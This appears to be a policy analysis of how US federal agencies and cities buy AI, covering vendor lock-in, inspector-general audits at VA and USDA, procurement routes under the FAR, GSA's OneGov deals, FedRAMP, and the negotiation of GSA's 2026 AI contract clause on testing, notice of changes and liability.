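Officials had most trouble with products they were already using. Some vendors added AI features under existing contracts and would not let the city opt out. Six officials described struggling to turn off AI features built into software their cities depended on. The theory of lock-in predicts this, because replacing a whole office system would cost far more than avoiding one feature seems to be worth. Cities could act when a product was easier to give up. One stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because officials were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

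A city's power to refuse a purchase also depended on its own rules. An official in a medium-sized city, given the pseudonym Rebecca, worked under a policy that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she turned the product down because that answer was unacceptable under the policy. Reviewers in other cities objected to similar answers but had no power to stop the purchases, many of which went ahead.

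The Army's experience also shows that a large buyer can turn down a vendor's terms before it depends on the product. Officials buying AI for the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle, received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. According to GAO, the fees would have come to more than $500 million a year. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for cheaper licences. It was negotiating over price, so the case does not show that the Army could obtain a safety test the vendor disliked.

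### Safeguards that needed no vendor's consent

Some of the weakest safeguards in 2026 were ones agencies could have applied on their own. VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which VA built. In January, the VA Office of Inspector General warned of a potential risk to patients (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and in June it published a full report (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026).

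The inspectors looked at 135 prompts (instructions to the chatbots) that VA staff had shared with one another. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patient care. VA had not tested these prompts for errors. It had not classed either chatbot as high-impact, so the safeguards that federal policy requires for high-impact AI did not apply.

VA treated a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, very differently. The scribe listens to a clinical visit and drafts a note for the patient's record, which is close to what staff were doing with the chatbots. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, so VA had to test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, train its users and monitor its performance. VA leaders said the chatbots were more like search engines. The inspectors rejected that comparison because chatbots write new text rather than find existing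 pages.

This comparison is useful because both chatbots were at the same agency. VA could classify its own uses of AI without asking Microsoft, and nobody outside the department prevented it from testing VA GPT. Yet the chatbot VA built had no more protection than the one it bought. Leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", citing OMB's wish to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors replied that the same OMB policy also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

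Inspectors found a similar pattern at the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Its rules require an authorization to operate before any computer system goes into use, which means a senior official must review the system's security and formally accept the remaining risk. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses (89%) had started without this authorization. The inspectors also asked for the department's assessments for eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact, but officials had not carried out or documented the assessments as required.

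The inspectors' explanation was that USDA had put AI adoption ahead of security and oversight. They did not separate AI the department had bought from AI it had built, so the 89% is not a figure for purchases alone. It also comes from an annual inventory in which staff reported their own uses, and the inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete. The inspectors do not mention vendors being slow to supply security documents. This may have happened in some cases, but a vendor cannot prevent a department from withholding its own approval.

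Both departments have accepted the recommendations. USDA planned to have a checklist for all technology purchases by June 30, 2026, and a process for assessing risks before AI reaches its network by the end of the year. VA aims to complete its new chatbot rules in April 2027, so staff may use chatbots in clinical work for more than a year after the first warning before the rules are ready.

### Missing terms and evidence of harm

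None of this shows that patients, disaster victims or city residents are worse off than they would have been without the AI. Task & Purpose noted that the January warning at VA included no specific case of the chatbots putting a patient at risk. The inspectors later searched VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

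That result is very weak evidence about safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify which records a chatbot had helped to write. Suppose a chatbot left an allergy out of a summary and a doctor then prescribed the wrong drug. Staff would probably report a medication error, perhaps without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The system could therefore show zero AI errors even if many had occurred.

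The VA inspectors illustrated the risk with a published test of AI-written clinical notes. In that test, the AI invented 1.5% of its output, and 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, so about 0.7% of the output was seriously wrong. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious (about 0.6% of such sentences). These rates are low but could add up across a large health service. However, they come from a different system, and doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes. Estimating harm would require both the chatbots' error rate at VA and the rate without them.

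The case in GAO's audit that comes closest to a performance failure is FEMA's system for assessing damage from the air. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of housing, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months before retiring the system. A wrong assessment might delay help to people whose homes were damaged, but GAO does not report whether this happened.

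In another purchase, VA hired a company to develop software that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost, and ended the work in January 2023, before the software entered regular use. VA had defined the need and the software was custom-built to meet it, so disappointing products are not limited to vendor-driven buying.

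The city interviews come closer to showing harm. Three officials came to regret how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the AI was in use and harms had appeared, when the terms were hard to change. Johnson and colleagues withheld many details to protect the cities' identities, so it is hard to judge how serious the harms were.

The missing authorizations at USDA are well documented, but inspectors wrote only that AI systems "could be vulnerable" to attack and did not report a breach. Most gaps in contract terms are also well documented, but the harm from them remains a possibility. A clause that allows testing after an award makes a product safer only if the product has faults and the agency uses the clause to find them and have them fixed.

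### Vendors, expertise or haste?

Officials often lacked the knowledge to ask for better terms. VA staff buying software to help assess benefits claims told GAO they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. They also found that VA's standard contract language for AI was out of date and did not protect veterans' information well enough. A city privacy specialist asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know which values were good. In another city, officials bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents false information.

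Vendors can benefit from this ignorance without refusing anything. City officials learned much of what they knew about AI from sales demonstrations, and said vendors did not volunteer basic information about their systems. Vendors may also influence policy. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues that industry leaders have a growing role in decisions about buying, testing and overseeing military technologies they stand to profit from.

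Agencies also repeat one another's mistakes. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed required officials to record lessons from buying AI. VA recorded no lessons from buying the suicide-prevention software, although it had several other AI purchases with the same aim. GAO recommended that each agency start collecting such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and all four agreed. More money for experts would also help, but agencies can share a good testing clause at very little cost.

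Haste played a large part, and officials had reasons for it. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval, and that by then the agency is no longer buying something innovative. An agency that spends two years perfecting its requirements may get good terms but an obsolete model. GAO accepts that vendor-driven buying can bring upgraded capabilities sooner, especially when a commercial product already exists.

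The benefit of speed may be large. CSIS cites an assessment of military exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven Smart System performed as well as a targeting unit from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But the assessment concerns productivity, and a targeting unit that works faster can also make mistakes faster.

| Case | What was missing | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
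| GSA's maintenance chatbot | A defined requirement | The vendor added it to another product |
| FEMA's planning tool | The power to require tests after the award | An existing contract was quicker |
| Early Project Maven | Documented requirements | The Pentagon wanted new capabilities fast |
| VA's benefits-claims software | Up-to-date security terms | VA's standard contract language was out of date |
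| Software already used by cities | The ability to turn off AI features | Vendors refused or had built the features in |
| VA's two chatbots | Testing and error tracking for clinical use | Leaders gave priority to rapid access |
| USDA's AI uses | Authorization before use, in 73 of 82 cases | The department gave priority to adoption |

The federal cases mostly support the rival explanation that safety terms were missing because the buyer cared more about something else. GAO's auditors do not describe any vendor refusing a requested safety term in the 13 purchases they reviewed. This may understate vendors' power, because GAO did not set out to count refusals and officials may not ask for terms they expect a vendor to reject. The cities, which are much smaller customers, asked for safety terms more often and met more resistance. This fits the prediction that a buyer's size matters.

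The causes can also reinforce one another. An official with little time is more likely to use an existing contract, and one with little expertise is less likely to notice what it leaves out. A vendor with a finished product and standard terms is well placed to sell to both. None of these studies fairly tests supply-led buying, which would require comparing similar products that the same agency bought in different ways, with the same staff and deadlines.

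GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which approaches would best meet agencies' needs. A senior GSA official compared the AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and advised agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two early leaders that Google overtook.

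## Which ways of buying AI leave room for safety terms?

The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not require the tests it wanted because it had ordered its planning tool through an existing contract. Federal officials can often buy similar products through several other methods, each of which starts from different terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the most common methods in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*.

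### Five routes

Agencies most often buy AI as a commercial product, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). They start from the vendor's commercial terms, including an acceptable use policy that lists what customers may not do with the product. An agency can ask for additional terms, but the vendor has to agree and often wants extra payment.

Many agencies instead get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, such as Microsoft's office programs. The old licence covers the new feature, so an official who wants AI terms has to reopen the whole agreement. This is even harder when one agreement serves many agencies. A presentation by ACC (2026), an association of company lawyers, describes one such agreement, which GSA negotiated for Microsoft 365.

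An agency can also order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products whose prices and terms GSA has already negotiated. The agency buys on those terms and has little authority to change them.

Officials have more freedom in a negotiated purchase under Part 15 of the FAR, where they invite proposals and can bargain over data, transparency and use. Tillipman says agencies often avoid this route for AI because it is slow. Other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR, offer the most freedom because they have no standard terms and contain only what the two sides negotiate.

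| Route | Whose terms are the default | Can the buyer require tests, documents and audits? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12) | The vendor's | It can test before the award; most other rights need the vendor's consent | Short up to $9 million, where simpler procedures apply |
| AI added to an existing licence | Those of the old licence | Only by reopening the licence | Almost none if the agency accepts the old terms |
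| Order from the GSA schedule | Those GSA negotiated | Mostly only what GSA obtained | About 21 days for a typical Pentagon order |
| Negotiated purchase (Part 15) | Open to negotiation | Yes, if a vendor accepts | About 97 days for a typical new Pentagon contract, and 322 for the largest |
| Other transaction agreement | Nobody's | Yes, if the vendor accepts | Depends on the negotiation |

The figures in days come from GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024). They are median times from solicitation to signature for Pentagon awards above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. They are only a rough guide to AI because GAO included everything from aircraft to office supplies and grouped awards by contract type, not by part of the FAR.

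The difference in speed between orders and new stand-alone contracts may also be smaller than it looks. Much of the speed of orders comes from the Defense Logistics Agency, whose computers place many routine supply orders in less than a day. At the Army, the median was 49 days for an order and 70 for a new stand-alone contract. But GAO's count excludes the time before the solicitation, when an official who wants careful safety terms will spend much of the extra time writing them.

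### What the commercial rules permit

*FAR Overhaul*, the new model text for Part 12, contains several rules that make safety terms harder to obtain. Officials must buy commercial products when available ones meet the agency's needs, and must look first in existing government-wide contracts such as the GSA schedule. They should generally not require a software vendor to supply technical information that it does not customarily give the public. Where practicable, they should let a vendor use its own system to test a product before delivery. They may add clauses beyond a fixed list only if their agency's own supplement to the FAR directs them to or they obtain a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from the FAR.

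A benefits agency can still refuse to buy a bad chatbot. Under the same text, officials judge offers by how well they meet the government's requirement, so the agency can put its thousand questions to each chatbot and reject any that gets too many wrong. The rule on vendors' own testing does not prevent the agency from running its own test too. The agency will have more trouble getting the vendor's unpublished test results or a right to repeat the test after an update.

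An official who writes down a safety need at the start has a better legal footing than one who tries to add a clause at the end. This is because the duty to buy commercial products applies only to products that meet the agency's needs, and the duty to accept customary licences applies only where those licences "satisfy the Government's needs". What counts as customary can also change. If banks and hospitals start to insist on independent audit reports, agencies will be able to ask for the same reports on commercial terms.

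Part 15 offers only a limited way around Part 12. For commercial purchases above $9 million, officials use Part 15 procedures together with Part 12, which prevails where the two conflict. They get the full freedom of Part 15 mainly when they buy something non-commercial, which since April 2025 has required a written justification and senior approval.

### The argument of *Buying Blind*

Tillipman argues in *Buying Blind* that the government is buying AI in ways that systematically limit its power to obtain protective terms. Congress and the agencies have written few binding rules for AI, so contracts have to provide most of the safeguards. But political leaders want speed, which pushes officials towards commercial purchases and existing agreements, where the vendor's standard terms usually prevail. The government then lacks adequate rights to audit a system, find out how it works, protect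 its data or leave the vendor. She notes that commercial terms also make it harder for a vendor to enforce special limits on use, but she considers the government's lack of protection the more serious failure.

In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem apply a similar argument to federal rulemaking. Their example is SweetREX, a tool built largely on Google's Gemini model. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with its suggestions had to justify their disagreement in writing. Federal law requires agencies to explain how they reached a decision and forbids them to rely on factors Congress did not intend them to consider. Goodwin and Salem say that to meet that standard, an agency needs to know how a model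 was trained, and that Part 12 is badly suited to making vendors disclose this. They conclude that agencies generally cannot buy such a model under Part 12 and still comply with rulemaking law.

That conclusion is too strong. An agency that must defend a rule in court has a clear need for the information, and Part 12 says only that vendors should "generally" not have to provide it. Tillipman (2026) also accepts in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the government can insist on broader rights than a customary software licence gives. Goodwin and Salem do not report that anyone asked Google for the information. Google's contract also did not require officials to presume that the tool's suggestions were correct until staff showed otherwise.

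Other transaction agreements are a better test of Tillipman's argument, because under them no procurement rule stops an agency from asking for any safety term. The Pentagon used them for its deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) describes Anthropic's, signed in July 2025, as a two-year prototype agreement. The Pentagon was free to ask all four companies for independent tests, notice of model changes and access for auditors. It also had some bargaining power, because the four companies were competitors and $200 million was still a large sum for Anthropic.

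Tillipman does not report which tests the four agreements require. Six months later, in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, which would remove vendors' own use limits. Tillipman's *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that Hegseth's strategy also treated testing, security approvals and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. A department that wanted safety evidence but could not get it would be unlikely to make its own tests easier to waive, so the rival explanation, that the buyer wanted something else, fits better here than a lack of legal room.

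Negotiating terms freely also takes more skill. The law that governs disputes under ordinary federal contracts does not cover other transaction agreements, so the two sides have to negotiate their own remedies. An official may secure the right to test a model but forget to specify what happens if it fails. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon has been losing experienced buyers through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. Some models also reach the military through another company, as Anthropic's Claude does through Palantir's Maven platform. In that case, a separate contract between the two companies may determine what the government can learn about the model.

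*Buying Blind* is most persuasive about civilian agencies that order from the schedule or receive AI through an old licence, because their officials may want a safety term but have no practical way to add it. It is least persuasive about the Pentagon, which had a way to change its terms and used it to ask for fewer restrictions.

### AI for a dollar

GSA has made the schedule more attractive through a programme called OneGov, in which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced a $1 offer of Claude to all three branches of government, soon followed by Google's Gemini at 47 cents. xAI then offered its Grok models for 42 cents, which GSA described as the lowest price and longest duration so far.

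GSA made the ChatGPT deal without a new competition, by changing the price list in a schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that already offered the product. Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI to the government, complained that the $1 price risked locking agencies in and would frustrate later competition. It also argued that ChatGPT Enterprise did not meet federal security requirements. GAO, which rules on disputes about contract awards, dismissed the complaint in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) because changes to an existing contract are outside its remit, so it never considered whether Ask Sage was right about lock-in or security. It dismissed a complaint about the Claude deal on the same day for the same reason.

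A nearly free trial can create lock-in because people start to depend on a product before anyone has seriously negotiated over it. Tillipman said in a webinar that most people stay with the AI tool they have because moving is "such a pain". In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argued that an agency that changes vendors after a trial has to pay for a new licence and go through the disruption of undoing months of dependence on the old product. The FAR contains a warning against "buying in", where a company offers a price below cost and hopes to recover the money later.

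By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access. GSA later estimated that its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and put the number of employees at 3.5 million, which is $400 per employee. If the estimate is sound, it gives a rough idea of what the trials would have cost at ordinary prices. But GSA did not explain the calculation in its announcement, and agencies might have bought far less at those prices.

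The first offers began to expire in 2026. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* originally listed August 10 as the last day for Claude, but FedScoop later reported September 30. As late as August, agencies could find little about what would follow. Google would charge per user, OpenAI planned to base prices on the number of users, and Anthropic had published no renewal terms. GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence") shows prices as of November 25, 2026.

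| Company | Early OneGov price | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per organisation | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agency whose staff used $2 million worth of tokens a year at OpenAI's normal prices would go from paying $1 to $1 million. The price rise is consistent with Tillipman's prediction that agencies' bargaining power would "not survive renewal". However, GSA obtained a 27-month agreement from OpenAI with no platform fee or minimum order, so an agency can reduce its use without a penalty. The agreement also includes GSA's AI terms, which GSA says help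 protect government data. GSA's announcement does not mention a right to test the models or to receive notice when they change.

GSA probably did better than a single agency would have, because it was bargaining for everyone and other companies were still charging cents. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, argues that scattered buying gives agencies inconsistent terms and wastes the government's bargaining power. She also defends the trials because they let agencies try a new technology before committing to a long purchase, which is a sensible way to avoid buying the wrong product. The trials would be safer if GSA settled the safety terms and the price after the trial before the trials began.

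Under central buying, every agency that orders from the schedule gets the terms GSA negotiated, so all of them benefit from a good testing clause and all go without if GSA forgets one. FAS, a science policy group, gives the same warning about state and local governments that share contracts.

### The cloud precedent

Federal agencies went through a similar change when they moved their data onto computers owned by private companies. In April 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica drew lessons for AI from its reporting on that move.

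A close parallel to the OneGov deals is a free offer from Microsoft. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and gave government customers a free trial of better security software. ProPublica found that once agencies had installed the software, switching to a competitor would have cost so much that they had little choice but to pay Microsoft when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined".

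Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request. It also told ProPublica that its prices were transparent and that agencies were free to use other vendors. ProPublica explains how a free offer can lock in a buyer, but does not say how many agencies wanted to leave and could not.

The Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to check the security of cloud services. FedRAMP's reviewers spent about five years on GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. According to an internal report quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026), the reviewers had low confidence in the product's security because they lacked detailed documentation. FedRAMP approved it anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it. ProPublica attributes the approval partly to a lack of resources to continue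 the review.

The GCC High review is stronger evidence of vendor power than anything in GAO's audit of 13 AI purchases. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for safety information for years, did not get enough, and approved the product anyway. Microsoft says it has taken comprehensive steps to meet the security requirements. FedRAMP's shortage of staff matters as much as Microsoft's size, because the reviewers could have refused approval and a better-staffed office might have done so.

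That office is now smaller. FedRAMP says it works with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says it has strengthened oversight. AI companies that sell cloud services to agencies must have FedRAMP's approval or be in the process of getting it. FedRAMP reviews security, so a benefits agency could not learn from its approval how often a chatbot misstates the rules on disability payments.

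FedRAMP also relies on outside assessors, whom the cloud companies choose and pay. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two firms had recommended GCC High although they could not fully examine it. One firm denied this and the other did not respond. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos, an assessor, told ProPublica that Microsoft's part in the process was like "leading the witness". FedRAMP knew of the problem and set up a private channel so assessors could raise concerns without angering their clients. GSA denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. Congress set a stricter rule for weapons, barring contractors' employees from most operational testing.

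### The case against special demands

Vendors and reformers argue that special government terms drive suppliers away, delay useful tools and reduce competition. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned that a draft AI clause GSA published in March 2026 could make every company on the GSA schedule choose between its commercial AI terms and its government contracts. Tillipman supports stronger protections but agrees that such terms would burden small and medium-sized companies most, because large vendors have departments to handle them. She also doubts that the leading AI companies would accept all of the terms, since federal contracts bring in only a small share of their revenue.

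These are forecasts about an unusually demanding draft, and neither source includes a count of companies that have stopped selling to the government. OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms in September 2026 and gave a 50% discount in the same agreement, but one large vendor's acceptance is weak evidence that a small company could afford to do the same.

There is better evidence that federal buying is slow. GAO found that the median time to award a Pentagon contract or order worth $50 million or more rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 in 2022. CRS, the research service of Congress, notes that delays can hamper military operations, and that the cost of adding more competition may eventually outweigh the gains. Employees who are waiting for an approved chatbot may also paste claimants' records into an unapproved one. In a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government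 professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

But these figures do not show that safety terms cause the delay. The reasons GAO lists for why an award can take longer include the complexity of the purchase, staff shortages and poor information from contractors. Clear standard terms might even save time, because officials would not have to write new ones for each purchase.

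Cheap commercial deals can also harm competition. A small company like Ask Sage cannot easily match a price of $1, and an agency that depends on ChatGPT a year later has less reason to consider Ask Sage's product.

Goodwin and Salem concede that negotiated purchases would be slower and that nobody benefits if an agency takes months to order basic items. They would reserve negotiation for AI that supports important government decisions. An agency loses little by accepting the vendor's usual terms for a chatbot that tidies up meeting notes. If it wants help deciding which housing rules to repeal, it has good reason to take the extra months to negotiate.

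## Can a government write safety terms back into AI contracts?

Many agencies lack the time and skill to negotiate safety terms separately for every purchase. In 2026 GSA tried a quicker method, a standard clause (552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR) that officials would insert into AI contracts and that would override the vendor's own terms. GSA published two drafts, heard objections from many of the companies it buys from, and issued a final text that took effect on October 19, 2026. The final text keeps some of the government's original terms and drops others.

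### From White House memo to contract clause

OMB's April 2025 guidance, memo M-25-22, covered control of government data, vendor lock-in, testing and documentation. But the memo instructs agencies and does not bind vendors, so an official still has to turn it into contract language and a vendor has to accept that language. In *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the law firm Wiley explains that GSA issued its clause under the memo, which directed agencies to put certain terms into AI contracts. With a standard clause, officials would no longer have to work out each AI term on their own.

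GSA released its first draft on March 6, 2026, alongside an update to its schedule contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The nine-page draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covers far more than data.

### What the March draft required

The strongest safety term gave the government the right to run automated assessments of the system at any time, in the form government staff used, with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Vendors had to supply the tools for this. The benchmarks counted as government data, so vendors could not train on them, and the government did not have to reveal them. This followed OMB's advice to use test data the vendor cannot see.

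Vendors also had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails or made its answers less truthful. Before withdrawing a model, a vendor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the replacement alongside the old one, for 30 days in the case of a major version. The agency could use those 30 days to ask both models the same questions.

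The vendor had seven days to give notice after identifying the change, so the notice could arrive after the damage. Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. The chatbot would give 200 extra wrong answers a day, or 1,400 in the week before the notice was due, and more if the vendor was slow to spot the problem.

To limit lock-in, vendors had to let agencies export their documents, conversation histories and other data in open formats that another system could read. In the earlier example, moving cost $12 million and the missing evaluation was worth $10 million, so export tools that cut the cost of moving by more than $2 million would make the agency's threat to leave believable.

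Other terms would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The system also could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not oblige a vendor to retrain its model. A vendor could apparently keep refusals trained into the model, but would have to switch off a separate filter that enforced its own policy. These terms would have removed vendors' restrictions without making the system more reliable.

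The draft set no maximum error rate and did not require a test before the award. Vendors had 30 days after the award to disclose which AI systems they were using, unless the contracting officer asked sooner, so an agency might not learn this until it had lost most of its bargaining power. The government could test a system, but no result counted as a failure under the clause, so an agency that wanted a pass mark had to write its own.

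The draft was also less rigid than its critics often suggested. When an agency placed an order, it and the vendor could agree to revise the paragraphs on licensing, data, privacy, portability and changes to the model. A vendor could therefore try to negotiate away the licence for any lawful purpose and the seven-day notice, but not the government's right to test, the ban on foreign AI or the rules on ideological neutrality, because those were in other paragraphs.

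### Who objected, and to what

GSA's suppliers objected quickly. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the market and leave the government less secure. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and published a heavily revised draft on June 17. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

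Much of the second round was about responsibility. A company that holds a government contract often sells a model that another company built. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the June draft would have extended its requirements to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies that had signed nothing with the government. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

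*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from both ends of the AI supply chain. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open-weight model may never receive any government data, and so cannot promise to protect it. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir also asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

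Nvidia had a good argument, because a publisher that puts a model online for anyone to download does not know who is using it. Palantir's argument was weaker, because a platform company chooses which models to offer and earns money from them. It may not be able to prevent a model's errors, but it can test the model, replace it, or buy only from developers that promise to report changes. If neither the platform nor the developer accepts responsibility, the agency bears the risk of a model it did not choose and cannot inspect.

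The Coalition's August *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected more narrowly to the clause's unclear scope and to duties that depended on things contractors could not control. Will reports that the Coalition said a contractor could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral, or force that company to reveal a model's intermediate steps. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted a narrower scope and time to correct violations. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence, but asked GSA to phase the rules in and reduce the compliance burden.

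Some companies also warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA. These warnings are weak evidence of what companies will do, since a vendor that intends to stay has the same reason to make them. But the leading AI developers have the means to carry them out.

### What changed by October

GSA published its final text in late September as a deviation from its existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. Officials could use it immediately in new contracts and choose to add it to existing ones, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

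| Point | March draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | GSA dropped this in June |
| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | GSA removed the ban in June |
| Government tests | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The final text keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | The final text keeps the seven-day limit |
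| Suspension | Until the vendor has dealt with performance problems | The final text lets the government suspend use at any time |
| Documentation | Known limitations, performance figures and other information on request | GSA exempted trade secrets in June |
| Liability | Reasonable costs of removing a system that broke the neutrality and truthfulness rules | GSA added a cap in June; in the final text it is 25% of the order |
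| Precedence | The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms | The final text keeps this |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe most of the June concessions. The trade-secret exemption could weaken the clause considerably. Federal vendors can now try to withhold information by calling it proprietary, as vendors did with many city officials. The exemption should not protect everything a vendor wants to keep private, but an official without legal help may struggle to argue that an error rate is not a trade secret.

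GSA also narrowed the clause from "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in the March draft to LLMs. This made the terms clearer but left out many systems that can cause serious harm. Software that matches faces at airports or identifies damaged buildings from the air usually contains no LLM, so an agency buying it cannot rely on this clause for a right to test it.

Within that narrower field, the final clause is broader than many standard terms. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that it covers chatbots, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and document tools in which an LLM is a material feature. The clause also overrides conflicting terms that users accept by clicking a button. A federal employee who clicks "accept" on a covered product should therefore not accidentally sign away the government's rights, which city employees could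 do with free tools.

GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument about responsibility. Contractors now have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and they must use "best efforts" when choosing and overseeing them. The contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, so Palantir did not get the release it wanted.

One change strengthened the government's protection. At the July listening session, Tillipman proposed protecting records that reveal how the government works, even if no single record does so alone. For example, if an immigration agency suddenly asked a chatbot thousands of questions about one country, the pattern could reveal a planned operation. The final text contains a similar definition, according to Will.

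Vendors therefore won substantial concessions on licensing, liability and scope, while GSA kept its tests, notices and power to suspend. GSA may have cared more about safety evidence than about freedom of use, or vendors may not have fought very hard over the tests. Automated testing adds little expense for a company that already lets customers send thousands of questions through an API, whereas unlimited liability or a duty to police other companies could be very expensive. The outcome is therefore stronger evidence that a central buyer can obtain safety terms that cost vendors little than that it can obtain expensive ones.

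### Political conditions and sourcing rules

GSA's March draft combined safety terms with conditions that had little to do with safety. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and OMB issued a memo on how to apply them. The draft turned these principles into duties for vendors. A model had to give truthful answers, prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. It also had to be nonpartisan and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

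Part of this is a reasonable safety requirement. A benefits chatbot that invents a deadline can cause someone to lose their payments, so one that says it does not know is safer. The government can also fairly want chatbots that do not campaign for a political party. But while officials can check a deadline against the rules, they have no agreed way to decide whether an answer about racial discrimination contains an ideological dogma.

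The draft's harshest special penalty was for breaking these principles. If the government ended a contract for that reason, the vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. A vendor that weakened its guardrails without notice did not have to make this payment, although the government could still use its ordinary contract remedies. Vendors also had to describe how they tested for breaches of the neutrality and truthfulness rules. The draft did not name tests for leaks or security flaws, though an official could ask for them under a general heading about risks.

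Pullin and colleagues say this was the one area in which the June draft was stricter than the March one. GSA removed most of the language after the summer's comments. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. This is softer than the June draft, but the March draft also required only "commercial efforts". The main change since March is therefore the removal of the ban on ideological dogmas.

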